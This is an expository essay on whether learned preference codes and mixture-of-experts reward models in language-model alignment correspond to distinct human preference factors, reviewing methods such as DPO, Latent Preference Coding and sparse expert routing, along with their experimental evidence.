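# Testing whether learned preference codes correspond to distinct human preferences

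## What preference codes are and what it means to interpret one

Preference codes are vectors that some language models learn from choices between answers. They are used in alignment, the late stage of training in which developers adjust an already fluent model so that people prefer what it writes. A choice between two answers can depend on accuracy, caution, brevity or many other qualities, and the codes are meant to represent those qualities without anyone listing them in advance. In *Latent Preference Coding*, Gong, Guan and colleagues (2025) train models with a codebook of K such vectors and state that each code corresponds to an underlying factor in people's preferences. Part of their evidence is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional vectors, on which prompts from different sources fall into clusters. Whether the codes do correspond to such factors is an empirical question,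 but answering it requires defining "correspond", and that definition depends on what the training data contain and how a model uses them.

### Preference pairs and the scores behind them

Each preference pair in the data consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. For example, one prompt from Gong and colleagues is "how can I kill a Python process". Of two invented answers to it, answer A gives only the command, while answer B gives the same command, explains how to find the right process number and warns that unsaved work will be lost. The annotator picks B. The record holds the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice. B is more cautious, more complete and longer than A, and any of these differences might have decided it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der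 Schaar, 2025) gives the practical reason for collecting data in this form, which is that people can say which of two answers is better far more easily than they can write a good one.

The annotator can be a language model instead of a person. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the *UltraFeedback* dataset by having GPT-4 rate four answers to each prompt on aspects such as instruction following. Gong and colleagues train on pairs drawn from this dataset, using the answer with the highest overall score as the preferred one and a random choice from the other three as the rejected one. Codes learned from these pairs can reflect only what influenced GPT-4's ratings, which may differ from what influences people.

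To learn from pairs, developers usually fit a reward model, a function r that scores answers so that preferred ones score higher. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of a choice:

p(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means adjusting r to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the gap, so adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to both scores doesn't change any prediction.

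The older procedure has two stages. Developers first fit the reward model, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the penalised problem has an exact solution, and that one can turn the solution round to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Their method, DPO for short, drops the separate reward model and fits this formula to the pairs:

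p(A preferred to B | x) = sigmoid( β log[π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)] )

Here x is the prompt, π is the policy (the language model in training), π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward of an answer is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under π to its probability under π_ref. If β is 0.1, the value that Gong and colleagues use for DPO, and training raises the log-probability of A by 5 and lowers that of B by 5, the reward gap is 1, which gives a 73% chance that A is preferred to B.

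### How one score can hide several reasons

Both methods assume that a single score lies behind all the choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, examine what happens when this assumption fails. They call information that affects the choices but never reaches the reward model "hidden context". In their example, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but greatly harms the students who need it.

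The score does not distinguish customers who disagree with each other from customers who are each inconsistent. Suppose that four in five customers have high incomes and always choose the other content, while the rest always choose the grant. The grant then loses 80% of its comparisons, and a Bradley-Terry fit sets the gap at log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The fit would be identical if all the customers had the same mild, unsteady inclination against the grant and each rejected it 80% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved more generally that, where hidden context exists and every pair is equally likely to be compared, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others. Under their model of choice, this ranking does not reflect how much is at stake for those who lose.

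One source of the problem is that people want different things. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes one group that wants detailed answers and another that wants concise ones. In that case, a single Bradley-Terry model rates both answers as equally likely to win. Another source is that annotators receive different instructions. In one part of a widely used Anthropic dataset, annotators judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness. Once developers pool the parts, the model has no information about which standard applied. Gong and colleagues add that a few words of the prompt can shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. For example, a question about killing a Python process calls for much less caution than one about killing a person.

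The usual remedy is a latent variable, a quantity z that nobody observes and that stands for whatever the data leave out. The single probability then becomes an average over the possible values of z:

p(A preferred to B | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(A preferred to B | x, z)

Suppose that for some prompt, brevity decides 60% of the choices and caution decides the other 40%. If response A wins 90% of the time when brevity decides and 20% when caution does, it wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62% of the time overall. A single score captures only the 62%, which looks like near-indifference even though each consideration strongly favors one response. An even split between two factors under which A wins 84% and 40% of the time would also give 62%. A model that fits many prompts at once has less freedom than this, but how much less is a separate question. We therefore need further evidence to determine what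 a fitted z represents.

The training objective does not supply that evidence. Both Poddar and colleagues and Gong and colleagues use variational inference, in which one network guesses a distribution q over z from observed choices and training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of those choices. In Gong and colleagues' version the bound is:

E_q[ log p(A preferred to B | x, z) ] − KL( q ‖ p(z | x) )

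The expectation is higher when z helps to predict the choice. The KL term measures how far the guess is from what a second network predicts from the prompt alone, which matters because the model has only the prompt when it later writes an answer. So the objective favours a z that is useful for prediction and easy to predict from the prompt, but it does not favour a z that a person could name.

### Discrete or continuous, by prompt or by person

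The form of z differs between methods. It is a continuous vector in Poddar and colleagues' method and one of K discrete codes in Gong and colleagues'. A finite list of codes appeals to anyone who wants to interpret a model because they can try to name each code, whereas a continuous space has no predefined units to name. Gong and colleagues call discrete variables the more interpretable approach.

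Discrete and continuous codes differ less in practice than in theory. Gong and colleagues' model mixes its codes using non-negative weights that sum to one, so the language model receives a blend that can vary smoothly from prompt to prompt. They also tried a continuous z in the same framework and measured preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher reward. The discrete version did better in all nine combinations of base model and training method, by 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points. With DPO on Llama3-8B, for instance, it reached 70.8%, against 69.5% for the continuous version and 69.3% for plain DPO. With 1,000 test pairs, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so most of the gaps are small, though their direction is consistent. Gong and colleagues say they chose discrete codes mainly because such codes are simple to implement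 and stable to train. Discreteness also makes codes easier to inspect, but it is not evidence that each code corresponds to a separate preference.

Whether z varies by prompt or by person matters more for interpretation. In Gong and colleagues' method it varies by prompt, and they leave differences between populations to future work in a footnote. The model therefore makes the same prediction for any two annotators who see the same prompt and answers, and it can only treat disagreement between them as chance. Poddar and colleagues instead infer z from several choices by one annotator. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, give each user weights over common reward directions and split those weights into a part that all users share and a personal deviation.

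Real disagreements do not fit neatly into the two kinds. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) closely examines 100 disputed examples from each of two datasets. In some, the prompt had two valid readings, and each answer served a different one. In others, annotators differed in their taste in format or style, or disagreed about which of two refusals was better. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates factors in the data, the task and the annotators, but warns that they interact. For example, readers from different groups may interpret an ambiguous sentence differently.

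Factors that vary by prompt tend to occur together with particular topics, a problem that personal factors largely avoid. For example, correct reasoning matters most in mathematics, and caution matters most in questions about weapons. A code whose weight rises on every mathematics prompt may represent a preference for correct reasoning, or it may equally well mark the topic as mathematics. With personal factors, one can hold the prompt fixed and compare people, but this isn't possible for a code that depends only on the prompt.

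### Four conditions for a correspondence

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, faced the same problem in mixture-of-experts reward models, which have several scoring heads (experts) and a router that sets each head's weight for each input. They ask for increasingly strong evidence: first, that the inputs sent to an expert share a recognisable theme; then, that the theme matches what the expert does well and what changes when someone alters its weight; and finally, that experts can combine into preferences absent from training. They note that a recognisable theme alone "may reflect only a partition of the inputs".

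Together, their protocol and a result from Eldagla and colleagues on which parts of a reward model the data can determine suggest four conditions for saying that a code corresponds to a preference factor. A preference factor is a quality that people can name and that affects which answer they prefer. The same conditions apply to experts, reward directions and any other learned component, and I use them to judge the views and tests that follow.

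1. The code's use predicts which factor decides the choice, beyond what the prompt's topic predicts. Among cooking questions alone, a code for brevity should carry more weight where brevity settled the choice than where accuracy did.
2. Setting the code's weight by hand moves that factor and few others. Raising the brevity code should make the model favour shorter answers and leave its treatment of errors or risky advice roughly as it was.
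3. The code's effect differs from that of the other codes.
4. Retraining finds the code again. After a new run from a different random start, some code should play the same role, whatever its number in the codebook.

Meeting one condition does not guarantee the others. A code's weight may closely track brevity while its vector has almost no influence on the answers, which only an intervention can reveal. If a dozen codes all shorten answers, each will pass an intervention test on its own, but the codebook will contain the same factor twelve times. Wang and colleagues check for such duplication by computing how strongly different experts' reward gaps correlate across all pairs.

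Retraining matters because different sets of components can make identical predictions. In Eldagla and colleagues' model, one can replace the reward directions with any invertible mixture of themselves and adjust the users' weights to compensate, without changing the overall reward or the training objective. How far this applies to codes depends on the constraints a method places on them. A code that met every condition except the one on retraining could still correctly describe one trained model, which is useful for auditing that model, but it would be weak evidence for a claim about the annotators' preferences.

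The list excludes predictive accuracy because a codebook gives a model extra capacity, which can raise accuracy even if no code has a meaning that people would recognise.

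## The case that the codes capture preference factors

Most of the evidence that Gong and colleagues offer for their codes is predictive accuracy, which is not one of the four conditions. They argue that a model can learn from overall choices alone which factors lie behind people's choices and how much each factor matters for a given prompt. Older methods for balancing several objectives need separate human feedback on each objective and weights set by developers. Latent Preference Coding (LPC) needs neither, which is an advantage because nobody has a complete list of what people value in an answer, and the list for a mathematics problem differs from the list for a story. The approach rests on the assumption that the prompt reveals which factors matter.

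### How a prompt becomes a blend of codes

LPC adds a codebook and two small networks to a language model. The codebook holds K vectors, e_1 to e_K, each the same length as the model's hidden state (the list of numbers from which the model predicts the next word). The prior network takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt and outputs K probabilities, one per code. The posterior network also outputs K probabilities, but it takes two hidden states, one for the prompt followed by the preferred answer and one for the prompt followed by the rejected answer. The preferred answer always comes first, so the input order reveals which answer won, and the posterior can be used only in training.

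Picking one code at random according to these probabilities would block training, since gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice. LPC gets round this with a standard device called Gumbel-softmax, which turns the probabilities p_k into mixture weights c_k:

c_k = exp((log p_k + G_k) / T) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + G_j) / T)

Here each G_k is a fresh random number and T is a temperature. Without the random numbers, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 stay the same at T = 1 and become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. A low temperature makes each sample close to a single code, and a high temperature blends many codes. Gong and colleagues do not report their temperature, so it is unclear how close their trained models come to using one code at a time.

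The model then forms the latent vector z as a weighted sum of codes:

z = Σ_k c_k e_k, where c = g · (sample from prior) + (1 − g) · (sample from posterior)

The prior's share of the blend, g, rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. If the posterior gives a code a weight of 0.8 and the prior gives it 0.2, the code's weight in the blend is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.65 a quarter of the way through training and 0.35 three quarters of the way through. The weights therefore come mostly from the better-informed posterior network early on and from the prior alone by the end, as they must when the model writes an answer. The model adds z to its last hidden state at every word of the answer, just before the output layer converts that state into word probabilities.

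The training objective is the bound from the previous section, with its KL term multiplied by a weight λ of 0.05. The bound itself follows from the fact that the log of an average is at least as large as the average of the logs. For the first term, the expected log-probability of the choice, Gong and colleagues assume that every value of z has its own reward function. Repeating the DPO derivation for a fixed z gives

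r_z(x, y) = β log[π(y|x, z) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z_z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt and on z but not on the answer, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers under the same z. This leaves the DPO formula with a policy that also depends on z. A code can stand for a preference in a formal sense because, if z equals a single code, that code defines its own ranking of possible answers.

Because the posterior has information about which answer won, it could select whatever code raises the winner's score, and the codes would then encode which answer won instead of a preference. The KL term penalizes this unless the prompt predicts the same code, but at a weight of 0.05 the penalty is modest. If the prior spreads its probability evenly over 32 codes and the posterior picks one with certainty, the KL term is log 32, or about 3.47, and the penalty is 0.17. Raising the predicted probability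 of the observed choice from 60% to 72% is enough to offset this, since it adds log(0.72 / 0.60), or 0.18, to the objective. The incentive to encode the winner weakens as g rises, because z then depends less on the posterior. Gong and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 and found that 0.05 worked well throughout. With any weight below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-probability of the choices, so λ is better understood as a tuned trade-off.

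### Why such a design might find factors

The design gives decent reasons to expect the codes to resemble preference factors. All prompts share one codebook of 32 codes, trained on about 62,000 pairs, which is more than 1,900 pairs per code. A code therefore cannot memorise individual choices and has to be useful across many of them. The weights are also never negative, so the model cannot use a code to favour brevity on some prompts and then reverse its sign to favour length on others.

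Gong and colleagues also cite earlier text-generation models whose discrete variables lined up with recognisable categories, such as the type of move a speaker makes in a dialogue. They add that discrete variables are less prone to posterior collapse, a common failure in which a model learns to ignore its latent variable. Outside preference learning, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman tried to make hidden states easier to interpret. In *Codebook Features*, they fine-tuned networks so that the hidden state at each layer was the sum of a few vectors from a larger codebook, with only a modest loss of performance.

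The resemblance to LPC is only partial, because Tamkin and colleagues limited each state to a small number of codes, while LPC's softmax gives every code in the codebook some weight. This difference hardly matters if most of the weight regularly falls on one or two codes. But if the weight is spread over twenty, a person would have to interpret the mixture of codes, and the individual codes might mean very little.

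### Accuracy on unseen pairs

The experiments use UltraFeedback, whose 63,967 prompts come from six existing datasets. Gong and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts for validation and 1,000 for testing, and trained for one pass over the rest. They used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one of which, Llama3-8B-Instruct, already had extensive training in following instructions. They combined each model with DPO and two related algorithms, IPO and SimPO. IPO pushes the gap between the two answers towards a fixed target, while SimPO drops the frozen reference model and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token. The bound does not strictly apply to IPO, as Gong and colleagues acknowledge, and the KL term is included there by analogy.

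The table gives preference accuracy in per cent, first without codes and then with them.

| Algorithm | Llama3-8B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69.3 → 70.8 | 70.1 → 69.9 | 71.9 → 73.4 |
| IPO | 68.0 → 70.6 | 68.3 → 70.3 | 74.2 → 74.7 |
| SimPO | 69.2 → 71.8 | 74.1 → 73.2 | 73.5 → 75.6 |

Accuracy rises in seven of the nine combinations, and the average change is +1.3 points. Both decreases occur with Llama3-8B-Instruct. Gong and colleagues suggest that this model's earlier training had taught it to adapt to different instructions, which left less for the codes to add. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the same model gained 2.0 points with IPO.

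Each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, from √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000). If the two models in a comparison had been tested on separate sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, and a gain of 1.5 could easily be due to chance. But they were tested on the same set, which reduces the standard error because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong cancel out. The standard error of the difference is then roughly √d / 1,000, where d is the number of pairs that only one of the models gets right.

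If DPO with and without codes disagreed on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the standard error would be 1.0 point, and the 95% interval for the 1.5-point gain on Llama3-8B would run from about −0.5 to 3.5. With only 50 disagreements, it would run from about 0.1 to 2.9. In either case, the intervals for the 2.6-point gains would exclude zero, while those for the falls of 0.2 and 0.9 points would include it. The preprint doesn't report the number of disagreements. These intervals also leave out variation from retraining, because the accuracy table has one figure per cell and no spread over training runs.

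The direction of the results is also some evidence that the codes help. If each combination were equally likely to rise or fall, seven or more of the nine would rise about 9% of the time. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the nine results share a test set and three base models and so are not independent. The codes probably help on average, by about a point, but most of the individual results are not enough to confirm it.

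The comparison with a continuous z is Gong and colleagues' best evidence that the gain is not just due to extra capacity. The continuous version lost to the discrete version every time and beat models with no latent variable in only four of nine cases, with an average change of about +0.2 points. Adding a prompt-dependent vector was therefore not enough to produce the gain, and the codebook seems to contribute something, though it is less certain what. The continuous z in this comparison is a random draw from a normal distribution, and Gong and colleagues chose discrete codes partly for their stability in training. The discrete codes could win because of that stability, without being any closer to human factors.

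Gong and colleagues also varied the size of the codebook, training DPO on Llama3-8B with 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 codes. Accuracy rose at first, peaked at around 32 to 64 codes and then declined. This fits the view that codes are factors, if eight codes are too few for the variety of human preferences and 256 are more than the data can fill. But accuracy often peaks in the middle when a model's capacity grows while its data stay fixed, and they offer overfitting as one explanation for the decline. The whole gain from codes in this setting is 1.5 points, so 1,000 test pairs are too few to locate the peak precisely.

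A best size of 32 also doesn't mean that there are 32 factors. Because z is a blend of codes, 32 codes can express far more than 32 patterns of preference, or far fewer if most codes receive almost no weight or several have the same effect. Counting how many codes carry substantial weight on a typical prompt, and how many ever do, would help to settle this, but the preprint doesn't include these counts.

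### Results on other benchmarks

Gong and colleagues also tested their models on two sets of school science questions (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The average score across the four rose in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 3.0 points, which is a more uniform result than the one for preference accuracy.

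Each of the largest gains comes almost entirely from one benchmark. For SimPO on Llama3-8B, the average rose by 2.9 points because TruthfulQA rose from 39.5% to 53.6%, while the other three scores fell. For IPO on Mistral-7B, nearly all of the 3.0-point gain came from GSM8K, which rose from 30.5% to 42.6%. In both cases, preference training without codes had pushed the score below the base model's, and adding the codes raised it above that level. Gong and colleagues take such cases as evidence that LPC reconciles competing factors. The codes could also be absorbing part of the training signal, so that the rest of the model changes less. TruthfulQA is a less independent test because UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from that dataset, though the overlap doesn't directly favour either version of the model, since both trained on the same data.

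For DPO, the preprint lists the scores of five runs with different random seeds. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B, the runs without codes scored between 39.6% and 40.5%, and those with codes scored between 41.0% and 48.4%. Every run with codes beat every run without them, which is stronger evidence of a benefit than any single cell of the accuracy table. But the spread among the runs with codes was about nine times as wide, so something that matters for mathematics varied considerably from seed to seed.

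The other changes are smaller. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, five of nine scores rose and four fell, all by less than a point. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a stronger model, the length-adjusted win rate of Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 12.8% to 15.6% with SimPO but only from 15.0% to 15.3% with DPO. Like preference accuracy, these scores do not measure what each code did.

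### Training on conflicting preferences

Two experiments address the question more directly by putting known conflicts into the training data. The first uses UltraFeedback's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Gong and colleagues built two datasets in which one of two ratings, chosen with equal probability for each prompt, decided the preferred answer. They paired truthfulness with helpfulness in one dataset and helpfulness with honesty in the other, and reported an accuracy for each rating.

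With truthfulness and helpfulness mixed, DPO's accuracy rose with codes from 62.2% to 63.8% on truthfulness and from 64.5% to 65.0% on helpfulness. Accuracy improved in eleven of the twelve such comparisons across both datasets and all three algorithms. The changes ranged from −0.1 to +1.6 percentage points and averaged about +0.6. Most are well within the sampling error calculated above, if the test sets were of similar size.

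The design also limits what even a large gain could show. A random draw decides which rating applies to each pair, and the prompt does not include the result. The prior network, which supplies z when the model is in use, receives only the prompt, so it cannot assign one code to pairs decided by truthfulness and another to pairs decided by helpfulness. LPC may still have learned a better compromise between the two ratings, but that would not be evidence of separate codes.

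The label-flipping experiment removes that obstacle. Gong and colleagues reversed a share of the preference labels in the training data, so that the worse answer counted as the preferred one, and added a special marker to the prompt of every reversed pair. They trained Llama3-8B on this data using DPO with and without codes, and measured accuracy on the original, unflipped test set. The version with codes (LPC) was more accurate at every share of flipped labels. With half of the labels flipped, its lead was larger than in the ordinary setting. They conclude that the codes let the model separate conflicting signals.

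This is an experiment with a planted factor, which is a good way to test a method that claims to find hidden ones, because the experimenters know what is there to find. It also shows why some cue was necessary. Let p be the probability that annotators prefer answer A, and let f be the share of flipped labels. Without a marker, the probability that the data record A as preferred is

(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = f + (1 − 2f)p

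If p is 80% and f is 20%, this comes to 68%, so A still looks like the better answer. If f is 50%, the result is 50% whatever p is, and no method could recover the original preference from the labels. LPC's success in this condition must therefore depend on the marker.

The planted factor was visible in the prompt. The marker was the same every time and identified the flipped pairs perfectly, so the prior network only had to detect it and shift weight to different codes. The experiment therefore supports a limited claim, that the codes can use a visible cue about which preference applies, and apparently use it better than DPO alone, which also had the marker in its prompts. This ability is useful because ordinary prompts also contain cues, such as the word "Python" in a question about killing a process, but those cues are rarely as reliable and are usually tied to a topic. According to the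 ICML abstract, LPC is also robust "against noise in data". The experiment is weak evidence for that, because mistaken labels in real datasets come without a marker.

The test prompts carried no marker, so the reported accuracy measures how well the models kept their normal preferences. Testing the same trained models with the marker would have shown whether they had also learned the reversed preference. Comparing the mixture weights on marked and unmarked prompts would have shown whether particular codes represented the reversal or the whole codebook had shifted slightly.

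### Useful codes and codes that are factors

The statement that each code corresponds to an underlying factor appears in the preprint's description of the architecture, before any experiment. It is a modelling assumption, like the assumption in a Bradley-Terry model that every answer has a score. A model can predict well even if such an assumption is false in detail. Suppose that one code gains weight on mathematics prompts and makes the model favour numbered steps, longer answers and correct arithmetic all at once. If GPT-4 tends to rate such answers highly, accuracy improves. But the code mixes three factors, so nobody could use it to ask for correct arithmetic in a short answer.

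The evidence better fits a weaker version of the claim, that the blend z as a whole carries information about what sort of answer suits a prompt. In their lay summary for the conference, Gong and colleagues describe preference as "a combination of latent factors", and one can read the experiments as evidence about that combination. The gains in accuracy and the flipping experiment both give this reading some support. Neither depends on the individual codes having separate meanings, and neither does the t-SNE plot, which maps blends, not codes.

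Direct evidence about individual codes is missing. The preprint doesn't name any code, list the prompts on which a code has the most weight, or include an answer generated under a single code. The abstract of the published ICML version makes the same general claims as the preprint's, and the proceedings entry doesn't link to source code or a trained codebook that others could inspect. The omission is a little surprising, because LPC makes these checks easy. The prior network already outputs a weight for every code on every prompt, so sorting prompts by weight takes a few lines of programming. To generate an answer under code 7 alone, one sets c_7 to 1 and all the other weights to 0. The five DPO runs on each base model would also have allowed a first check on whether retraining finds the same codes, but the preprint compares only their benchmark scores.

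## The case that training decides whether components separate

Wang and colleagues inspected the components of a kind of model closely related to that of Gong and colleagues, who did not inspect their codes one by one. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training leaves components entangled, meaning each one mixes several factors or behaves almost like the others. They attribute this to the training objective because they kept the architecture and data fixed, added three terms to the loss, and got components that behaved differently from one another. If they are right, a model with 32 slots for preference factors will not necessarily learn 32 different factors.

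### How a mixture-of-experts reward model works

For a prompt x, the router gives the K experts (scoring heads) non-negative weights, π_1(x) to π_K(x), which sum to one. Expert k gives answer y a score r_k(x, y), and the reward is the weighted average:

r(x, y) = Σ_k π_k(x) · r_k(x, y)

In these models, each expert is a single vector, and its score is that vector's dot product with a hidden state from a frozen reward model. Averaging the scores therefore gives the same result as averaging the vectors first, so the design closely resembles LPC's blend of codes.

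Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, train such a model by minimising

−log Σ_k π_k(x) · sigmoid( r_k(x, preferred) − r_k(x, rejected) )

If people belong to groups with different reward functions, a single Bradley-Terry model provably has an error that no choice of reward function can remove. This is a reason to fit several experts, but the fitted experts won't necessarily match the groups.

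Nothing in the loss requires the experts to differ. If all five experts in a model score the preferred answer 1 point higher than the other, the predicted probability is 73% whatever weights the router sets, so changing the weights would not reduce the loss. Training separates the experts only when doing so improves predictions, and the improvement may be small if the frozen model already supplies good features. On a large pool of general preference data, Wang and colleagues measured 83.5% accuracy with a single head and 84.8% with a conventional mixture of 20 experts.

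Shen and colleagues add a term that stops one expert from dominating. The term is smallest when every expert has equal weight on every prompt, so it also makes the weights less informative about which expert suits which prompt. They still report that their experts separate different preferences. On RPR, a dataset that labels pairs by attributes such as humour and scientific rigour, they picked the most accurate expert for each attribute and got an average accuracy of 92.1%, compared with 65.9% for a single-head model and 76.3% for the best heads of an ensemble.

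The two groups' findings are compatible. In RPR, the preferred answer can reverse when the attribute changes, so identical experts would fit the data badly. General preference data may contain fewer such reversals. Picking the best expert for each attribute after training also doesn't test whether the router uses that expert for that attribute.

### The three added terms

To define the terms, let H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k be the entropy of a set of weights, and let Δ_k be the lead that expert k gives the preferred answer over the rejected one. Wang and colleagues add the following to the loss, each with its own multiplier:

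- Sparsity: the average over prompts of H(π(x)) / log K
- Balance: −H(m) / log K, where m is the average of π(x) over a batch of prompts
- Diversity: the average of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)² over all pairs of experts i and j

With five experts, equal weights on a prompt give a sparsity term of 1, while weights of 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 give about 0.2. The router could reduce the term to 0 by sending every prompt to the same expert, so the balance term favours even use of the experts across the batch. Five identical experts that each received a fifth of the prompts would satisfy both terms. The diversity term penalises this because the leads of identical experts are perfectly correlated.

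### Recovering four hidden categories

Wang and colleagues' three levels of evidence each rule out a weaker explanation. If an expert's prompts share a theme (coherence), the routing is not arbitrary. If the expert also judges those prompts better than other experts do (correspondence), the router is not just sorting prompts by topic while all the experts score answers in the same way. If new weights produce new preferences (composability), the experts are useful beyond the training mix.

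The controlled experiment uses the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, in which Reddit users' votes decide which of two replies counts as preferred. The questions come from 16 forums, which the researchers grouped into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained five experts without giving the model these categories, then labelled each expert with the most common category among its highest-weighted validation prompts. Expert purity is the share of an expert's highest-weighted test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on the same category.

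The sparse MoE model, which has the added terms, reached a purity of 84.8%, against 60.8% for the conventional version. About 41% of the test questions are academic, so a router that ignored content would score roughly 41%. Its specialisation was 5.56 points, against −0.43 for the conventional version, and its experts covered all four categories. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%.

The researchers also ran an ablation, training one model for each combination of multipliers, which shows more clearly what each term does. In this table, an entropy of 1 means equal weights, and 0 means that one expert has all the weight.

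| Terms in the loss (multiplier) | Entropy per prompt | Entropy of average use | Correlation between experts | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 74.4% | −1.0 |
| Sparsity (0.5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 54.8% | −0.6 |
| Balance (0.5) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 43.2% | −0.3 |
| Sparsity (0.5), balance (0.5) | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 43.2% | 0.1 |
| Sparsity (0.5), balance (0.5), diversity (2) | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 5.8 |

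Sparse and balanced routing alone left the experts highly correlated and barely specialised. Adding the diversity term separated them, which supports the view that the usual objective causes the poor separation.

Purity is much less stable than specialisation. In the six runs that used all three terms and kept all five experts in use, specialisation stayed between 3.3 and 5.8 points, but purity ranged from 47% to 86%. The highest purity in the ablation, 92%, came from a run in which the router had collapsed onto one expert. Purity depends only on each expert's highest-ranked prompts, so an expert with almost no influence can still score well.

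Accuracy by category only partly supports the idea of one specialist per category. In one trained model, the cooking expert was right on 68.4% of cooking pairs and 46.3% of fiction pairs, a contrast expected of a specialist. But one other expert was the most accurate on all three remaining categories, and the router did not give that expert the most weight on academic or professional questions.

An ordinary single-head model also beat every expert by 8.0 points on academic questions, 6.0 on professional questions and 2.1 on fiction questions. The single-head model's scores are slightly uncertain, because its category scores imply an overall accuracy of 73.9%, while the overall figure reported with them implies 70.5%. Even if each category score were 3.4 points lower, the single-head model would still beat every expert on academic and professional questions. The experts therefore specialised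 more by getting worse outside their own category than by getting better within it.

### Results on general preference data

Wang and colleagues then trained 20 experts on pairs sampled from preference-700K, which pools data from many sources and has no known categories. For each expert, a language model read the 20 validation prompts with the highest weight on that expert and described what they had in common. A second model judged whether each of 200 test prompts fitted the description. Description fidelity is the correlation between these yes-or-no judgements and the router's weights, averaged over experts.

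Fidelity was 0.38 for sparse MoE, 0.29 for the conventional mixture and 0.15 for Shen and colleagues' method, so conventional routing could already be described fairly well. Specialisation differed much more, at 15.13 points for sparse MoE and 0.09 and 0.04 for the other two. Because this dataset has no categories, the researchers measured each expert's specialisation on the 10% of test prompts where it had the most weight. Sparse MoE's overall accuracy was 83.8%, about a point below the conventional mixture's.

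Five human annotators also rated five experts per model on a scale from 1 to 5. They found the prompts grouped by sparse MoE significantly more coherent than those grouped by the other models. They also rated its descriptions higher, but that difference was not statistically significant.

An expert's description can fail even when the expert is specialised. One description, about technical advice in software engineering, had a fidelity of −0.19, so prompts that fitted it tended to get less weight. Yet the expert outperformed the average by 19.5 points on its highest-weighted prompts. As the number of experts rose from 10 to 50, fidelity peaked at 30 experts, while specialisation fell steadily.

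### Kinds of prompt or kinds of preference

All 20 descriptions name a kind of prompt. One expert's prompts ask for solutions to competitive mathematics problems, another's ask for computer code, and three experts' descriptions are about harmful or illegal requests. None names a quality of an answer, such as brevity or caution, because the model that wrote them saw only prompts and had instructions to describe a feature of the prompt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It also applies to the router, which never receives the answers.

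The specialisation result gives some information about preferences because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so an expert can be more accurate than the others only if it scores answers differently. The competition-mathematics expert beat the average by 32 points on its highest-weighted prompts, so it had learned something about mathematical answers that most of the others had not.

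A learned preference code could correspond to correct reasoning, numbered steps, or a familiar layout for the final answer. Distinguishing these possibilities would require response pairs on the same topic that differ in only one of these qualities.

### Adapting to new preferences

The adaptation experiment provides stronger evidence about how the experts judge answers. Wang and colleagues froze the experts trained on preference-700K and retrained only the router on 50 pairs for one RPR attribute at a time. They used a method from Shen and colleagues that sets target weights for each pair as follows:

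new weight of expert k ∝ old weight · exp(−L_k / τ)

Here L_k is the negative log of the probability that expert k gave to the observed choice, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour the expert with the lowest loss. The router then learns to output the targets. With τ at 0.001, an expert whose loss is 0.01 lower than another's gets e^10, or about 22,000, times as much weight. Each target therefore puts almost all its weight on one expert, although the router can still learn a blend when different experts have the lowest loss on different pairs.

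Average accuracy over seven attributes rose by 25.81 points to 72.1% with sparse MoE and by 9.57 points to 53.5% with the conventional mixture. Both started below 50% because the better answer on a given attribute is often the worse one by general preference. Sparse MoE gained most on humour and entertainment, from 29.8% to 80.6%. On factual accuracy it gained only 4.7 points and finished below the conventional mixture, at 83.6% against 89.2%.

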